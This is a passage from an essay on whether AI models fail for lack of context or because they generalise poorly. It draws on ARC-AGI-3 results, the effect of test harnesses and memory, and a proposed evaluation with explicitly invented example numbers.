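| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

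When GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a model has understood the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions, even once they could finish the games.

Astra also developed its own shorthand for recording the games. In one game, it planned a move with the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which meant lengthening one coloured mechanism and shortening another.

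The near-perfect result depended at least as much on the model as on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness, which did make a large difference. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning kept in OpenAI's tests, and it scored only 38.3% on a public set of games that are easier than the private ones.

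A better reason for caution is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that this happened with the earlier puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 named the correct colours although the prompt gave only numbers, so it had probably seen the format before. The private games are meant to be very different from the public ones, but a developer could generate thousands of other games for practice without outsiders knowing.

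Models can also cost far more than people. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried.

Even so, the results make it hard to maintain that models always need more experience than people. Training a model takes far more data than a person ever encounters, but the trained model can then work out the rules of a new game in fewer moves than most people. Unlike most work, each game has a fixed goal, and the same action always has the same effect, which the player sees immediately. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the perfect score and users' complaints about the model's faults.

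### The case for missing context

A new employee often lacks judgement too. Patel guessed that researchers who join Sutskever's company take about six months to become productive on balance, and the company presumably hires people who learn quickly. During those months they learn things that are rarely written down, such as which experiments have already failed, whose approval matters and what the boss means by "soon". If a colleague corrects them five times a day, they will receive about 600 corrections in six months.

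A coding agent may get three sentences of instructions and a copy of the code, and the next day it starts again from the same point. On this view, maintainers reject its patches because it makes the mistakes any newcomer to the project would make. Even an excellent programmer who had just joined wouldn't know that a colleague was already rewriting the password-reset page. The developers in METR's first trial, who were slower with AI, were working on projects they knew well, and the AI's lack of that knowledge may have been part of the reason.

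OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that a model can seem unintelligent because it lacks memory. When the company's researchers watched GPT-5.6 Sol play, the model did not seem very bright. It thought for a long time before each move and made little progress. The researchers then found that the official test deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The test also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture of the grid takes about 4,000 characters, so the model could see only the last 40 or so pictures.

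OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized text instead of deleting it. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Someone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model was bad at planning. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra found an even larger improvement.

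Those tests also suggest that keeping the private reasoning explains only part of the improvement. With Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", there should have been little reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. A fuller record of the game probably helped too.

Missing context does not explain every failure, though. When a model fixes one bug and brings back another, both bugs are in the conversation. The existing `normalise_email` function is in code the agent can read. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote seven near-identical pairs of branches, it was not missing any information it needed for a better design.

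Experienced newcomers also know that they lack context. They look for an existing function before writing one, and ask whether anyone else is working on the reset page. An agent that doesn't ask may lack context because it lacks the judgement to seek it.

### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose a maintainer rejects the seven-line login patch and explains that all email addresses should go through `normalise_email`. A model could keep this lesson in its current conversation, in a file of notes or in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

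**In the conversation.** The model can read the maintainer's exact words for as long as they remain in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. It can apply the comment to the next patch within seconds, without further training, but it loses the lesson when the conversation ends. In a very long conversation, the software has to delete or summarise the older parts, and a summary may leave out the reason for a rule. The ARC-AGI-3 scores with reasoning kept are the clearest 2026 results for this kind of learning, though they measure only what a model learns within one game, not what it carries over to the next.

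A model can keep what it learns on the job in notes. A line in a file, such as "use `normalise_email` for every address", will still be there next month, and other agents can read it. But notes contain only what someone thought worth writing down, and the model has to find them at the right moment. In the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra chose its own notes and scored about 30 points lower than when it kept everything, so it evidently left out things it later needed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 11 points higher than Astra under the same conditions, which suggests that models differ in how well they decide what to remember.

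Good procedures can make up for a weaker model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system around an open model that ran on a single graphics card. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without training on the test games. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's first prize for papers with a system that keeps a complete history of each game and lets the model search it with code.

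Some even higher scores are less informative. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program and test it against what happened. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with another elaborate system. Both results are for the public games, on which the ARC Prize Foundation can score 100% with a program that only replays people's moves. The foundation also found that procedures written with a few games in mind may not help with others. One raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In such cases, the people who designed the procedure supplied part of the judgement.

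Further training could in principle change a model's weights to teach it a habit that is hard to put into words, such as looking for existing functions before writing new ones. The habit would take up no space in the conversation, and the model wouldn't have to look it up. But training is the riskiest option, because the model may draw the wrong lesson from a correction or get worse at other tasks. A company would also have to make sure that what a model learned from one customer's private code did not turn up in another's.

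The available results come from puzzles. SOAR, an entry in the 2025 ARC Prize, trains a language model on its own attempts at solutions, and solved up to 52% of the original ARC puzzles. Faisal reports that in 2026 a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the harder second version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a score of 24% for the previous year's winner, though on a different set of puzzles. These systems avoid the hardest part of learning on the job, which is keeping earlier lessons while learning new ones. CompressARC, for example, can discard its network after each puzzle.

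Sutskever expects learning on the job to be central to advanced AI. He imagines releasing an AI like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of such a model could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they learned, which people cannot do.

### Separating missing context from poor generalisation

If a model lacks only context, supplying the context should close the gap. An evaluator could take a software project and give the same material to a model and to experienced programmers who have never worked on it. The material would include the code, past discussions and, say, 50 of the maintainers' corrections. Both would then write patches for new issues, and maintainers would review them without knowing who wrote which. The evaluator would also need patches written without the extra material. The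 acceptance rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Who writes the patches | Code only | With discussions and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers new to the project | 40% | 70% |
| Model, if it mainly lacks context | 35% | 67% |
| Model, if it generalises badly | 35% | 45% |

The model would score 35% in the left-hand column under either explanation, so that column doesn't show which one is right. Most published tests of coding agents measure something similar.

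A smaller gain for the model would not be conclusive, because the model may have overlooked or forgotten the relevant correction, so the evaluator should ask it afterwards what the maintainers had said. If it can't answer, the problem is its memory or how it searches its notes. If it can state the rule but still breaks it, more context is unlikely to help.

The new issues should also deliberately differ from the corrections. After the correction about `normalise_email`, one issue could involve an email address on another page. A second could involve telephone numbers, for which the project has a different function that nobody has mentioned. A third could involve a security log that has to record addresses exactly as people typed them, so calling `normalise_email` would be a mistake. A model that had merely lacked context should handle all three about as well as the programmers do. If a model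 instead gets the first right, writes its own code for the telephone numbers and alters the addresses in the log, it has learned the correction too literally, which would be evidence of poor generalisation.
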